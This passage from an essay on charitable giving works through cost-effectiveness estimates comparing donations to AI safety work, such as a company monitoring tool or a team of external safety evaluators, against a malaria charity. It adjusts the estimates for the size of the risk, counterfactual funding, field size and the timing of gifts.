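At 1%, she should choose malaria regardless of the field's size. At 20%, she should choose AI safety, though by a small margin if the field is ten times as large. At 5%, growth in the field would change her choice from AI safety to malaria. The estimates are also proportional to the risk, so if she thinks it is 0.1%, she should divide every AI figure by ten, which makes malaria the better choice in all but one case.

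These figures describe an average use of the next dollar, and her choice may be better or worse than average. Suppose a company asks her to help pay for a monitoring tool. If there is a 50% chance that the company would build it anyway, the 5,800 lives become 2,900. If the tool also helps the company sell more capable models, and this cancels a quarter of the remaining benefit, about 2,200 are left. Given how rough the estimates are, that is practically the same as the figure for the malaria charity, which has much better evidence behind it.

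Now suppose a team of experienced evaluators wants to check whether companies' safety fixes work, and has permission to inspect them. Her gift would pay for 20 people for two years at $250,000 each. If there is a 10% chance that someone else would fund the team, and its work doesn't speed up AI, the estimate is about 5,200 lives. She should fund the team if it can hire those people and she believes the 5% figure.

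If the field spent $10 billion a year, the same calculation would give about 520 lives. The evaluators would then have to be nearly four times as effective as the field's typical next project to match spending on malaria. They might be that effective if most of the new money had gone to work inside companies, but she would need evidence from the team's earlier reviews before assuming so.

She may also wonder whether to wait. If Anthropic's employees and founders gave the field the extra $360 million a year estimated earlier, the value of her next dollar would fall by about a quarter, which is a reason to give soon. But if these new donors would fund the same evaluators, her money would only let the evaluators start earlier. An earlier start is worth most if companies are about to train or release a model that nobody outside has checked.
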